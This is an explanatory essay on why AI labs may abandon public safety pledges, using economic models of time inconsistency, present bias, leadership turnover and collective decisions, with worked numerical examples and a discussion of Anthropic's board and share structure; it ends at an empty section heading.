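# Founder, staff, board and investor turnover and the promises of AI labs

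## What does it mean for an organization to go back on its own promise?

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, have often said publicly that they will test models for dangerous abilities before release, set computing power aside for safety research, or slow down if certain risks appear. A pledge is an organization's public commitment to future conduct, whether or not a court would enforce it. Labs have kept some of their pledges and weakened or dropped others. By the time a pledge falls due, the people who were at the company when it was made may have left, or newer colleagues and shareholders may outnumber them. Yet when a lab drops a pledge, critics usually say that it broke its word, as if a single agent had promised one thing and then done another.

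Suppose that in year 0 a lab promises a costly safety measure for year 5, such as a long outside review of its strongest model before release, and then releases the model without it. The chief executive who wrote the pledge may still be in charge and have changed their mind because the delay now seems too expensive. Or nobody may have changed their mind, because that executive left in year 3 and still believes in the review, while the person who cancelled it never did. The two cases look much the same from outside but call for different remedies. A leader who expects to weaken needs a way to constrain their own later decisions, whereas one who expects to be replaced has to worry about a successor's.

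### How one agent abandons its own plan

Economists have a fairly exact account of how an agent can abandon a plan without having learned anything new. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a person who chooses the best way to spend a fixed stock over time and is free to reconsider later. He concluded that this person generally will not follow the plan, even if everything they expected about their future desires and means turns out to be true. This is time inconsistency, in which the plan an agent judges best today is no longer the one it judges best when the time comes to act, though nothing unexpected has happened.

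The last condition matters a lot for labs. If a lab cancels its review because somebody has invented a cheaper test that works as well, it has broken the letter of its pledge, but any consistent planner might have done the same. A reversal is time-inconsistent only if no surprise explains it.

Strotz traced the problem to how people discount the future, giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones. He might put a special weight on drinking champagne next September 26 because that is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the day approaches. Or the weight might depend on how far off September 26 is, in which case it probably grows as the day approaches. This second kind of weight can reverse an agent's ranking of two future dates as time passes. Strotz proved that the only exception is what he called the harmony case, in which each further year of delay shrinks a benefit by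 the same proportion. Such an agent weighs 1957 against 1958 the same way in 1956 as in 1957, so it sticks to its plan.

He wrote that the decision-maker "may be a firm or an individual". In a closing footnote, he suggested that groups face similar trouble, as when a government resolves to balance its budget next year instead of this year.

In the version of this idea that economists now use most, an agent gives the present a weight of 1 and later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The agent multiplies a benefit by the discount factor δ (delta), usually a little below 1, for each period it lies in the future. The agent also multiplies every future benefit once by β (beta), however distant the benefit is. If β is 1, the agent discounts at a steady rate and Strotz's harmony case holds. If β is below 1, the agent has present bias, which means it puts extra weight on the present compared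 with all later dates.

In these terms, the lab's review will cost 10 units in year 5 and bring a benefit of 14 in year 6. For now, we treat the lab as one agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95.

| Viewed from | Weight on the cost | Weight on the benefit | Cost of 10 | Benefit of 14 | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | βδ⁵ = 0.464 | βδ⁶ = 0.441 | 4.64 | 6.17 | Review |
| Year 4 | βδ = 0.570 | βδ² = 0.542 | 5.70 | 7.58 | Review |
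| Year 5 | 1 | βδ = 0.570 | 10.00 | 7.98 | No review |

In year 0 both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so β reduces them by the same proportion and doesn't affect the comparison. The benefit comes a year after the cost, so the agent discounts it by one extra year, to 14 × 0.95 = 13.3, and compares that with the cost of 10. The same comparison holds in years 1 through 4, and throughout that time the agent can sincerely say that it means to carry out the review. In year 5 the cost is due immediately, so β no longer reduces it, but the benefit is still a year away and is now worth only 14 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 7.98. The agent calls the review off, although it has learned nothing new and its β and δ haven't changed. If β had been 1, the comparison in year 5 would still have been 13.3 against 10, and the review would have gone ahead.

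This result depends heavily on setting β at 0.6. That is a common value for illustration, and the economist David Laibson used it in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) to draw his chart of the function. But the plan collapses only if β is below about 0.75, and measured present bias is often milder than that. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and found an average β of 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.643 to 0.857 on the latter. At 0.938 the agent would value the benefit at about 12.5 in year 5 and keep its plan. At 0.750 it would value it at 9.98, nearly a tie. If the review had promised a benefit of 11 instead of 14, the agent would have abandoned the plan even at a β of 0.938. Mild present bias therefore threatens pledges that were barely worth making, while overturning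 a clearly worthwhile one takes a strong bias. A board arguing over a product launch also may not have the same β as the typical subject in these studies.

According to Strotz, an agent that sees this coming has two options. It can precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. In the example, the plan is worth 6.17 − 4.64, or about 1.5 units, to the agent in year 0, so it would give up as much as that in year 0 for a device that made the review impossible to cancel. A public pledge is a weak device, since breaking it does some damage to the agent's reputation. The other option, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to choose only among plans that the agent will actually follow. A lab that planned this way and couldn't bind itself would never have promised the review. Strotz thought that people precommit less often than his theory might suggest because the future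 is uncertain and they will give something up to keep their options open. A lab has the same reason to hesitate before promising something about technology five years away.

### From successive generations to successive selves

The β-δ function originally described different people. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, studied how much each generation of a society would save for later generations. The Nobel Prize (2006) committee, which honoured Edmund Phelps that year, explained their idea with a family. Suppose you care equally about your child's consumption and your grandchild's, but more about your own, and your child has the same preferences about their own consumption and that of their descendants. Then you will want your child to save more than they will choose to. You disagree because each of you puts your own generation first,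 even though neither of you has changed your mind.

In this setting β measures a shortfall in altruism. *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008) quotes Phelps and Pollak, who call altruism perfect when a generation weighs itself against the next one exactly as it weighs any later generation against its successor, so that β equals 1. When β is below 1, each generation takes a little extra for itself and hopes the next will be thriftier. Phelps and Pollak modelled this as a non-cooperative game between generations. According to the Nobel Prize committee, they found that forcing every generation to save more could leave all of them better off. Each generation would rather not be forced, but it may accept this if its descendants are forced too.

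Almost thirty years later, Laibson applied the same function to a single person. *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy* (Laibson 1996) notes that it replaces Phelps and Pollak's players, the non-overlapping generations of a dynasty, with one person's selves at different times. His example is someone who wants today to quit smoking next year but, when next year comes, wants to put it off for another year. Laibson's 1997 paper distinguishes these selves by the periods in which each controls the decision. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the person who decides in year 0 is also the one who decides in year 5. Fels and Zeckhauser make the same point about their closely related model, which they apply to generations but which they say would fit the periods of one person's life equally well.

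For a person, the "later self" is a figure of speech. Strotz wrote that a man who drops yesterday's plan is today "a different person with a new discount function". But a smoker who lights a cigarette after resolving not to remembers his resolution, and his own lungs suffer. We can hold him to the resolution because he made it. In an organization, the later self can actually be a different person, who joined in year 4, never heard the arguments for the pledge and earned no credit for making it.

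Strotz came close to describing such an organization. He imagined a family of brothers, each of whom cares to different degrees about himself and the others. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income from an estate, then dies, and control passes to the next. The brother in charge knows that his successor will divide the money differently, so he may tie it up in an irrevocable trust or give extra to his favourites while he still can. Strotz meant this as an analogy for one person's life. Taken literally, it is a case of turnover, in which the family's policy changes every year because a different brother is in control, even though no brother changes his mind.

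Phelps and Pollak's generations, like Laibson's selves, all have preferences of the same form and differ only in where they stand in time, but a new chief executive may value different things from the founder. Suppose that both discount steadily, with β = 1 and δ = 0.95, but that the successor thinks the review will be worth 10 in year 6, while the founder thought it would be worth 14. The successor compares 9.5 with 10 and cancels. The founder would have compared 13.3 with 10 and gone ahead. Neither is time-inconsistent, yet the lab has done exactly what the present-biased agent did. Philosophers who regard organizations as agents with their own aims might add that the lab changed its mind even though no person in it did, but both executives would still be consistent.

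### Who holds control of a lab

Control, here, is the power to decide whether the lab keeps a pledge. Four groups can hold some of it.

Founders and executives have the most direct control over whether a lab keeps its promises. They set budgets and release dates, and they can let a pledge lapse without an announcement by never assigning people to it. This group changes when members resign or when the board dismisses them or appoints others. Many founders and senior researchers have left OpenAI, for example.

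Staff rarely have a formal vote on a pledge, but they do the work it requires. They can object, refuse, or take their skills to a competitor, and those who own shares may also have votes. Hiring and departures change this group continually.

A company's directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. The board changes when terms end, a director steps down, or the company adds seats. It matters a great deal who elects the directors. Investors supply money, usually elect some of the directors, and may negotiate veto rights. They change when the company issues new shares or when shareholders sell theirs, which happens every trading day on a stock exchange.

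Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an example of how these powers interlock. Before it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), describes how they were filled. Common shareholders elected two directors, the co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares elected one. The other four seats, one of them vacant, belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a guardian body, meaning a board or trust that is separate from ordinary shareholders and has power over directors so that it can protect a stated mission.

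The filing rearranged this. It creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) says the trust will still elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders get 50.1% of the vote on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, which gives staff a share of control. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special vote lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. In Mowshowitz's reading, the trust runs the company from then on. The board will also split at that point into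 three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any one year.

Control can also shift through dilution, without a quarrel or a resignation. Suppose twenty people start a lab and all believe in its pledge. Five years later all twenty are still there, but the lab has 2,000 employees, so they make up 1% of the staff. If they began with 60 of the company's 100 shares and the company has since sold 100 new ones to investors, they own 30% without having sold any. If three of them formed the original board and it has since added four outsiders, they can lose every contested vote.

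Companies can guard against some dilution. Anthropic's founders, for example, have arranged to hold a fixed percentage of the vote, which does not shrink when the company issues more shares, as the voting power of a fixed number of shares would. According to loops, a simple majority of Anthropic's board could issue additional authorized stock before the filing, though certain issuances triggered protections for existing holders if the preferred investors' director did not approve. No share class keeps founders from becoming a smaller part of the staff as the company hires, and each year's recruits may know the pledge only from the company's website. Founders can therefore keep a majority of the votes even when almost none of the people who would have to carry out the pledge helped make it.

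## How can a change of mind be told from a change of people?

A lab may drop the year-5 review because its leader is present-biased, or because a successor never valued the review as highly as the founder did. Suppose the successor has no present bias but values the benefit at only 7, while the founder valued it at 14. An outsider who sees only the pledge and the release can't tell whether a present-biased leader or this successor dropped the review.

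But the two would answer differently if asked in year 5 about a review in year 10. The present-biased leader would favour it, as in year 0, and might sincerely promise it. The successor would refuse, because for them the drawbacks outweigh the benefit however far off the review is.

### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) separates three properties of an agent's preferences that economists often treat as one. These properties concern choices such as whether to take $100 on one date or $105 a week later.

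- **Stationarity:** on any given day, the agent's ranking of two dated payments depends on their sizes and the gap between them, and not on how far off the pair is.
- **Time invariance:** the agent's ranking depends on how far off the payments are, and not on the calendar date. Someone who would wait a week for an extra $5 in January would also do so in June.
- **Time consistency:** the agent ranks two payments on fixed dates the same way as those dates approach.

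For the lab, we can put these as three questions about a review that costs 10 and pays off a year later.

| Decision-maker | Asked in year 0: hold a review now? | Asked in year 0: hold one in year 5? | Asked in year 5: hold it now? | Properties that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder who stays, no present bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Present-biased leader | No | Yes | No | Stationarity, time consistency |
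| Founder, then successor | Yes | Yes | No | Time invariance, time consistency |
| Founder short of cash in year 0 only | No | Yes | Yes | Stationarity, time invariance |

Stationarity means that the two answers given in year 0 agree. Time invariance means that the two answers about an immediate review agree, and time consistency means that the two answers about the year-5 review agree. Any two of these properties imply the third, because there are only three answers and if two of the pairs agree, all three answers agree. So a lab can reverse its plan only if stationarity fails, as it does under present bias, or time invariance fails, as it does when the decision-maker is replaced.

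Time invariance can also fail when nobody has been replaced. In week 0, Halevy asked first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between $100 at once and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in week 4 and the same amounts in week 5. In week 4 they made the second choice again. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 61 changed their answer. Only 3 of the 61 fitted the textbook pattern of present bias, in which time invariance holds. Another 25 had shown no present bias in week 0 but still changed their answer in week 4, and 18 of these had become less patient. An observer who knew only their plans and their final choices would probably have diagnosed present bias in all 18.

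In these counts, a difference of one dollar qualifies as a change of mind. If we ignore such small differences, the number of inconsistent students falls from 61 to 47, but 3 still fit the textbook pattern and 24 still changed after a stationary start. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash on one of the two dates. A lab might also be short of cash in year 5. So a failure of time invariance shows that something about the decision-maker changed, but not whether it was the person or their circumstances.

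### Six explanations for a dropped pledge

The most useful test is to ask whether the people who made the pledge would have kept it if they had still held control and had known today's facts. This separates a change in who holds control from all other explanations. Other evidence is then needed to distinguish the others from each other.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | Would the makers have kept the pledge? |
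| --- | --- | --- |
| Present bias | The same leaders put the review off but go on promising it for the next model | No |
| New information | A discovery about costs or benefits, made after the pledge, changes the minds of its supporters too | No |
| Changed values in the same person | The same leaders no longer want such a review at any date, and no new fact explains why | No |
| Replaced controller | The people who cancelled arrived after the pledge, and the people they replaced still act on it elsewhere | Yes |
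| Shift of power among people who all stay | Everyone holds the same view as in year 0, but votes, shares or authority have moved | Yes, with their old share of power |
| No real plan | Budgets, staffing or private messages from year 0 show that nobody meant to hold the review | No |

Turnover can happen without being the reason a pledge was cancelled. Suppose the founder with β = 0.6 leaves in year 3, and the successor who values the benefit at 7 cancels the pledge in year 5. The founder would have cancelled it too, so it would be a mistake to blame the successor for the outcome, even though the successor made the decision and never believed in the pledge.

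A shift of power is easy to miss because the list of names stays the same. If a founder who favours the review holds 60% of the votes and sells a quarter of that stake to a co-founder who has always opposed it, the supporter is left with 45% and the lab cancels the review. Both founders can truthfully say that they haven't changed their minds.

For this test, what departed founders say they would have done is weak evidence. They no longer bear the burden of the review or risk losing customers to a competitor while it runs, so they can easily say, and even believe, that they would have held it. If they now run another lab and face the same choice there, their actions are better evidence. The order of events also matters. If a leader cancels the review in year 5 and its supporters resign in year 6, the resignations are a consequence of the reversal and can't have caused it.

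If nobody ever meant to hold the review, the lab may have been dishonest, but it wasn't time-inconsistent, because it had no plan that it could later abandon. The best evidence of this dates from the time of the pledge, and a private message calling the pledge a publicity exercise would be especially strong. A missing budget in year 0 doesn't prove much, because the review was still five years off.

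New information is probably the hardest explanation to rule out, since something relevant nearly always happens between a pledge and its due date. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people who keep revising their plans toward the more tempting option aren't necessarily time-inconsistent, though researchers have often assumed they must be. In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% did so on the day. Strack and Taubinsky show that perfectly consistent people could produce the same result.

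In their version, each person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged on the day and preferring the healthy snack by 5 units, and an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy one by 1 unit. Someone who doesn't yet know how they will feel expects the healthy snack to be better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they order it. Suppose that 38% of people don't know in advance and 62% do. Then about half order the healthy snack (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2), a fifth want it on the day, and everyone who switches moves to the unhealthy one.

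Their general result, which covers the common case where people like options less the further these are from a single favourite, sets an even stricter test. An observer can reject time consistency only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking always reverses the earlier one, whatever happened in between. This is very hard to show for labs, because a lab usually drops a given pledge once, in a market that has changed since it made the promise. Even if ten labs weakened their testing pledges in the same year, all ten could have been reacting to the same news.

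In the published version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) add that an observer can identify time inconsistency where people can put a price on their options. In year 0 and again in year 5, a lab could record the most it would pay to keep the review. News might raise or lower that amount, but across many pledges the average shouldn't fall if the leaders are consistent and judged the odds correctly. Outsiders rarely have figures like these, so they have to rely on documents, votes and the later conduct of the people involved.

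### Groups whose members never change their minds

So far the example has had one leader at a time, but most labs have several founders and a board. A group can reverse its plan even if all its members stay, keep the same share of power and remain consistent as individuals. Suppose two founders discount steadily, one at 0.9 a year and the other at 0.5, and the lab gives their views equal weight.

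| Years ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient founder's weight | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Impatient founder's weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Average divided by the previous year's | | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Each founder's discount factor is constant, but the lab's rises from 0.70 for the coming year to about 0.81 for the year after next, and approaches 0.9 for years further ahead. The impatient founder gives distant years so little weight that the patient founder's preferences mostly determine the lab's.

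Both founders agree that the year-5 review would cost 10 and bring a benefit of 14 a year later. Discounted to year 5, that benefit is worth 12.6 to the patient founder, who wants the review, and 7 to the impatient one, who doesn't. In year 0 their average weights are 0.311 on year 5 and 0.274 on year 6, so together they compare a cost of 3.11 with a benefit of 3.83 and promise the review. In year 5 they compare 10 with 0.70 × 14 = 9.8 and cancel it. The impatient founder opposed the review all along, but in year 0 hardly cared about what would happen in year 5. Of the six explanations, this is present bias, but in the pair's joint decisions rather than in either founder's preferences.

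Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is very general. Suppose that the members of a group share the same stream of benefits, and that each is time-consistent but their discount factors differ. If the group prefers one plan to another whenever all its members do, its collective preferences must be time-inconsistent unless they simply follow one member's. Jackson and Yariv later published this working paper as an experimental paper in 2014 and a theoretical one in 2015.

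Jackson and Yariv's proof starts from the fact that a group that is consistent in their sense must use a single constant discount factor. Our two founders might compromise on 0.7. Suppose a change of plan would gain them 48 units this year, lose 140 next year and gain 100 the year after. The change is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 to the patient founder and 48 − 70 + 25 = 3 to the impatient one. At a factor of 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the lab would reject a change that both founders want. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct a case like this for any compromise between the members' factors. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because if no majority shares the same discount factor, plan A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

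Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment, published in 2014 as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*. Sixty people at UCLA each made 38 choices as a "planner" for groups of three, whose members had discount factors set by the experimenters. In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same payoff either way. The planner could give each of the first two 105 tokens at once or 160 a period later. Summed over these two members, the early payment is worth 210 and the late one 176. If both payments are delayed by another period, the early one is worth 116 and the late one 136, so a planner who just adds up the values will switch to the later one. Three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and only one of the sixty was time-consistent.

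However, the planners in this experiment made all their choices at one time, as Millner and Heal (2018) point out in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, a reply to both papers. In terms of the lab's three questions, the experimenters compared the two answers given in year 0 and asked nothing in year 5. They therefore found strong evidence against stationarity but learned little about whether planners would go back on a plan.

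The objection to the theorem is similar. According to Millner and Heal, what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is really stationarity combined with time invariance. A group whose members discount differently can't have stationary preferences unless one member dictates, but it can still be time-consistent if it gives up time invariance. To do this, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year, then rescale the weights to add up to one. Our founders start at 50% each, and by year 5 the patient one would have 95% of the weight. Together they would value the benefit at about 12.3 against a cost of 10, so they would hold the review as planned.

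Millner and Heal give an example of why this could be fair. Ada and Bertha are twins who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half, while Bertha has saved. A planner with time-invariant preferences ignores the past and divides what is left equally again, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would say that Ada has already had her share. Similarly, an impatient founder who got the quick product launches they wanted in years 1 to 4 has less claim to an equal say in year 5.

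They think time invariance is more realistic when different people decide at each date, as when successive generations of a country choose how much oil to extract. Each generation weighs only the opinions of people alive at the time. But they note that time invariance holds only if the mix of patient and impatient people stays the same. A lab whose new recruits are less patient than the people they replace wouldn't meet that condition.

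It seems to me that Millner and Heal are right that inconsistency isn't a logical necessity for such groups.

A narrower claim still holds for groups that decide afresh each year with fixed weights, as company boards mostly do. A director has one vote in year 0 and one in year 5, and an impatient director's vote does not shrink by half each year. Founders who want the shifting weights would have to arrange them in advance, for example by giving the patient founder a veto over the review.

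Evidence from households suggests that people who live together sometimes manage something similar. In *Consume now or later?* (2014), Adams and colleagues used household spending data to ask whether apparent inconsistency comes from individuals or from differences and renegotiation between them. They could explain the spending without assuming that any individual had non-stationary preferences. Millner and Heal go further and read the result as support for time-consistent households whose weights change over time.

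The theorem also guarantees only that some plans will reverse, and there may be very few of them. If the founders' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the lab promises the year-5 review and then cancels it when the benefit is between about 11.4 and 14.3. If they are 0.95 and 0.85, the range is only about 10.9 to 11.1. Moderate differences in patience therefore can't explain why a lab would drop a pledge that was clearly worthwhile when it was made.

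Real groups may not decide by adding up their members' preferences. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) put 60 people in Rennes into groups of five that stayed together for three sessions, four weeks apart. The groups decided how much money they would accept sooner instead of €500 later, to be shared equally. They held four straw polls before each final vote, and the median vote won. A decision counted as patient if it refused to take any less to get the money sooner. About 81% of group decisions were patient, compared with 42% of individual decisions. The groups showed no significant time inconsistency, but a simulated planner who combined the same members' individual answers was significantly inconsistent on one of two measures.

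This is consistent with the theorem, because the groups came close to the exception it allows. The group's decision matched the member's own preference more than four times out of six for 78% of the patient members and none of the impatient ones. The groups were consistent largely because the patient members got their way. The experiment involved only twelve groups and small sums. Nobody joined or was replaced between sessions, so it can't show whether a group would stay patient after its patient members left.

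## Why does the prospect of losing control make leaders put off costly promises?

A leader who may lose control can put off a costly promise year after year, even without present bias. Suppose a founder discounts the future at a steady rate and still believes in the pledge, but may be out of the job next year. Economists who study governments have found that someone in this position can behave just like a present-biased person, because later costs and benefits will matter less to them if they have lost power by then.

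Amador (2004), in *A Political Economy Model of Sovereign Debt Repayment*, studied a country whose political parties take turns in power. A party that will probably lose power soon is unwilling to save, and it knows that whoever governs next will be just as impatient. Amador showed that a single consumer with hyperbolic discounting, which the β-δ function approximates, faces the same problem. This impatience can make a government more likely to repay its debts, because its politicians can't build up savings and so expect to need loans again.

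Aguiar and Amador (2011), in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation*, put this idea into a model of economic growth. They assumed that a party values spending more when it is in power, which could happen for several reasons. Parties may disagree about what to buy, so each prefers its own purchases. A ruling party may also take an unfair share through corruption, or the responsibilities and temptations of office may change how it weighs the present against the future. If holding power today gives a party no advantage in later elections, its discounting matches Laibson's function exactly.

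### How the chance of losing office changes the weights

*A Theory of Government Procrastination* (Furusawa and Lai, 2013) has the simplest model for our purposes. Two parties compete for office, and each period is one term. Both parties, like the citizens, discount the future at a constant rate, set by δ. A party gives full weight to society's costs and benefits in the periods when it is in office. In other periods it gives them a smaller weight, α (alpha), which is at least 0 and less than 1. Furusawa and Lai's reason for the difference is that a ruling party gains something extra when the public is doing well, such as political capital or more ease in carrying out its other policies.

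Now take a party that is in office today and looks k periods ahead. It will be in office then with probability p_k, in which case a benefit has a weight of 1. With probability 1 − p_k it will be out of office, and the benefit has a weight of α. The average of the two is p_k + (1 − p_k)α. The party also discounts for k periods of delay, so the full weight is

δ^k [p_k + (1 − p_k)α].

For example, suppose δ is 0.95, α is 0.5, and whichever party is in office has an 80% chance of winning the next election. The ruling party's chance of being in office is then 0.8 one period ahead. Two periods ahead it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because the party can either win twice or lose and then return. The chance keeps falling towards 0.5 in later periods.

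| Periods ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of being in office | 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.608 |
| Average weight before discounting | 1 | 0.900 | 0.840 | 0.804 |
| Weight after discounting | 1 | 0.855 | 0.758 | 0.689 |
| Weight divided by the previous period's | | 0.855 | 0.887 | 0.909 |

The values in the last row start at 0.855 and rise towards 0.95, whereas they would all be 0.95 for a party that was sure of staying in office. They rise because the party is certain to be in office now and much less certain to be there next period, but its chances of being in office are almost the same in the tenth and eleventh periods. It is therefore impatient about the near future and fairly patient about the distant future, like a present-biased agent.

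If today's winner has no advantage in the next election, its chance of being in office is the same probability p in every later period. The party then discounts the future with an ordinary β-δ function, where β = p + (1 − p)α. For two evenly matched parties and an α of 0.5, β is 0.75.

Suppose a government project costs 8 once and yields 1 in every period forever, starting at once. At a discount factor of 0.95, those benefits are worth 20 to the citizens, so the government should go ahead. But the party in office gives the next period a weight of only 0.855. If it waits one period, it loses a benefit of 1 but reduces the cost, as it sees things today, from 8 to 0.855 × 8 = 6.84. That saves 1.16, so it prefers to wait. It doesn't want to wait a second period, because that would save only about 0.78 more and lose 0.855. In Furusawa and Lai's general test, a party prefers acting at one date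 to acting at the next if the later date's weight divided by the earlier date's is at least (c − 1)/c, where c is the cost. Here that threshold is 7/8, or 0.875, and the ratio is 0.855 for the first delay and 0.887 for the second.

So the party sincerely wants someone to carry out the project next period. But when that period comes, whoever is in office makes the same calculation and also wants to wait one more period.

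The party in office gains from waiting only if the other party is in office next period, which has a one-in-five chance of happening. If it is out of office by then, it will give the cost only half as much weight. If it is still in office, it will face the same cost at full weight and will have lost a period of benefits. Furusawa and Lai compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side waits in the hope that the other will bear the cost.

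### Why this is different from short-sightedness

A government might also neglect the future because it discounts heavily. With a constant discount factor of 0.855, it would value the project's benefits at about 6.9, less than the cost of 8. It would then reject the project at every date and refuse to promise it for the next period. By contrast, a party that fears losing office is willing to promise the project, and might even pay for a law that forced the next government to carry it out.

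The difference also matters in the long run. In Aguiar and Amador's model, ruling parties slow a country's growth, but investment still eventually reaches its best level, provided citizens discount at the world interest rate. This is because every ruling party, however much it favours the present, weighs two distant periods against each other as the citizens would.

A project's outcome depends on its cost and on what each party expects the other to do. Furusawa and Lai looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing only its own. The cut-offs below follow from their formulas and the numbers in our example.

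| Cost of the project | What the parties do |
| --- | --- |
| Up to about 6.9 | Whoever is in office acts at once |
| Between about 6.9 and 15.6 | One party always acts and the other always waits, or both act with some probability |
| Between about 15.6 and 20 | Neither party ever acts, though the project is worth more than it costs |

At a cost of 8 there are three equilibria. In two of them, one party acts whenever it is in office and the other never does, so the project may have to wait for an election. In the third, each party acts with a probability of about one half in each period. A party delays at this cost only because its rival might carry out the project instead. If it is sure the rival never will, it goes ahead immediately.

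Trust makes no difference if the project costs 17. The party in office values the benefits at only about 15.6, since it will be out of office for many of them, so acting now would leave it worse off by about 1.4. It would gain if the project took place later, whereas a merely short-sighted government would not want the project at any date. The party in office would most like to wait six periods. Each later government also prefers to wait six periods, so the project never happens.

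Furusawa and Lai found that projects do better if governments can carry them out in parts. At a cost of 8, there is an equilibrium in which each government completes about half of what remains. Even at a cost of 17, governments can keep making small contributions if each expects the others to stop for good once one fails to contribute. In practice, this would require each new government to know what its predecessors did and to care about keeping the contributions going.

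A party with more secure control is more willing to take on expensive projects. If α is 0 and a party's chance of governing is the same in every later period, the party will refuse a project that costs 12 when that chance is 50%, but accept it when the chance is above about 58%. More secure control for one party can delay cheap projects, however, because the weaker party may start waiting for the stronger one to act. Furusawa and Lai suggest China's fast construction of high-speed railways as an example of what a dominant party can do, though they call such evidence anecdotal. They also found that both parties generally delay less if voters reward whichever one acts.

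### When a leader expects the successor to disagree

So far both parties have wanted the same project and differed only in when they held office. A leader who expects a successor with different aims has another reason to depart from the policy they would otherwise choose, and this reason may lead them to act sooner.

Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, considered a conservative government that wants little public spending and knows that a bigger spender will replace it. If the conservatives borrow now, their successor will have to repay the debt out of tax revenue and will have less to spend. Borrowing also makes taxes too low today and too high later, which even the conservatives dislike. They borrow anyway if they are "stubborn", which means roughly that they care more about the level of spending than about this distortion. The successor then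 spends less than it would like but more than the conservatives would have spent.

A model that Alesina and Tabellini published in 1990 gives a different reason to borrow. *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (Pettersson Lidbom, 2000) explains it with a government that likes defence spending and expects to lose power to one that prefers welfare. If the first government borrows to buy more defence, most of the repayment will come out of the welfare budget, which it doesn't care about much. In this model, both kinds of government borrow more when they expect to lose. In Persson and Svensson's model, a left-wing government that expects to lose pays off debt instead, so that its successor will find it easier to spend.

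Pettersson Lidbom tested the two predictions on 277 Swedish municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. The study estimated that a right-wing government certain of losing would have 15% more debt than one certain of staying in power, while a left-wing government certain of losing would have 11% less, as Persson and Svensson's model predicts. The estimate relies on how often power changed hands in each municipality, so it could be wrong if politically unstable places also borrow differently for other reasons. A statistical test gave no sign of this, but such tests can miss real differences. Still, the results suggest that politicians adjust their policies to the successors they expect.

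These governments use debt because a successor can't easily cancel it. Harstad and Kessler argue in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (2024) that governments sign environmental treaties for a similar reason. In their model, as in Furusawa and Lai's, turnover gives each government a β below 1. If β is 0.75, a government would like its successors to cut pollution by a third more than they will choose to, and a treaty lets it bind them. This makes treaties easier to form. Without present bias, no more than three countries will join a treaty that makes each of them fully account for the harm it does to the others. If β is 0.75 and pollution does a tenth as much harm in each foreign country as at home, up to eight will join. But if the only way to enforce the treaty is to retaliate later, a government with a very strong present bias will break it.

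Debt doesn't always bind a successor, however. In *Heterogeneous Borrowers in Quantitative Models of Sovereign Default*, Hatchondo, Martinez and Sapriza built a model in which patient and impatient policymakers alternate, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 per quarter. Each discounts the future at a constant rate. A patient policymaker may borrow an amount that they would repay but an impatient successor would not. If that successor takes over, the country defaults, even though nobody has changed their mind. Hatchondo and his co-authors point out that the change of policymaker doesn't require an election, since a new finance minister may be enough.

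These defaults were common only when changes of power were rare. In simulations with a 1.5% chance each quarter that the type of policymaker would change, 96% of the changes from patient to impatient led to a default. With a 2.5% chance, only 4% did. Lenders in the model can see who is in office and charge more when an impatient successor is likely. At 2.5%, this makes heavy borrowing too expensive, so the patient policymaker borrows less and leaves a debt that the successor is willing to repay. At 1.5%, the extra interest is low enough that the patient policymaker risks borrowing heavily after a run of bad economic results.

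### Does the argument carry over to companies?

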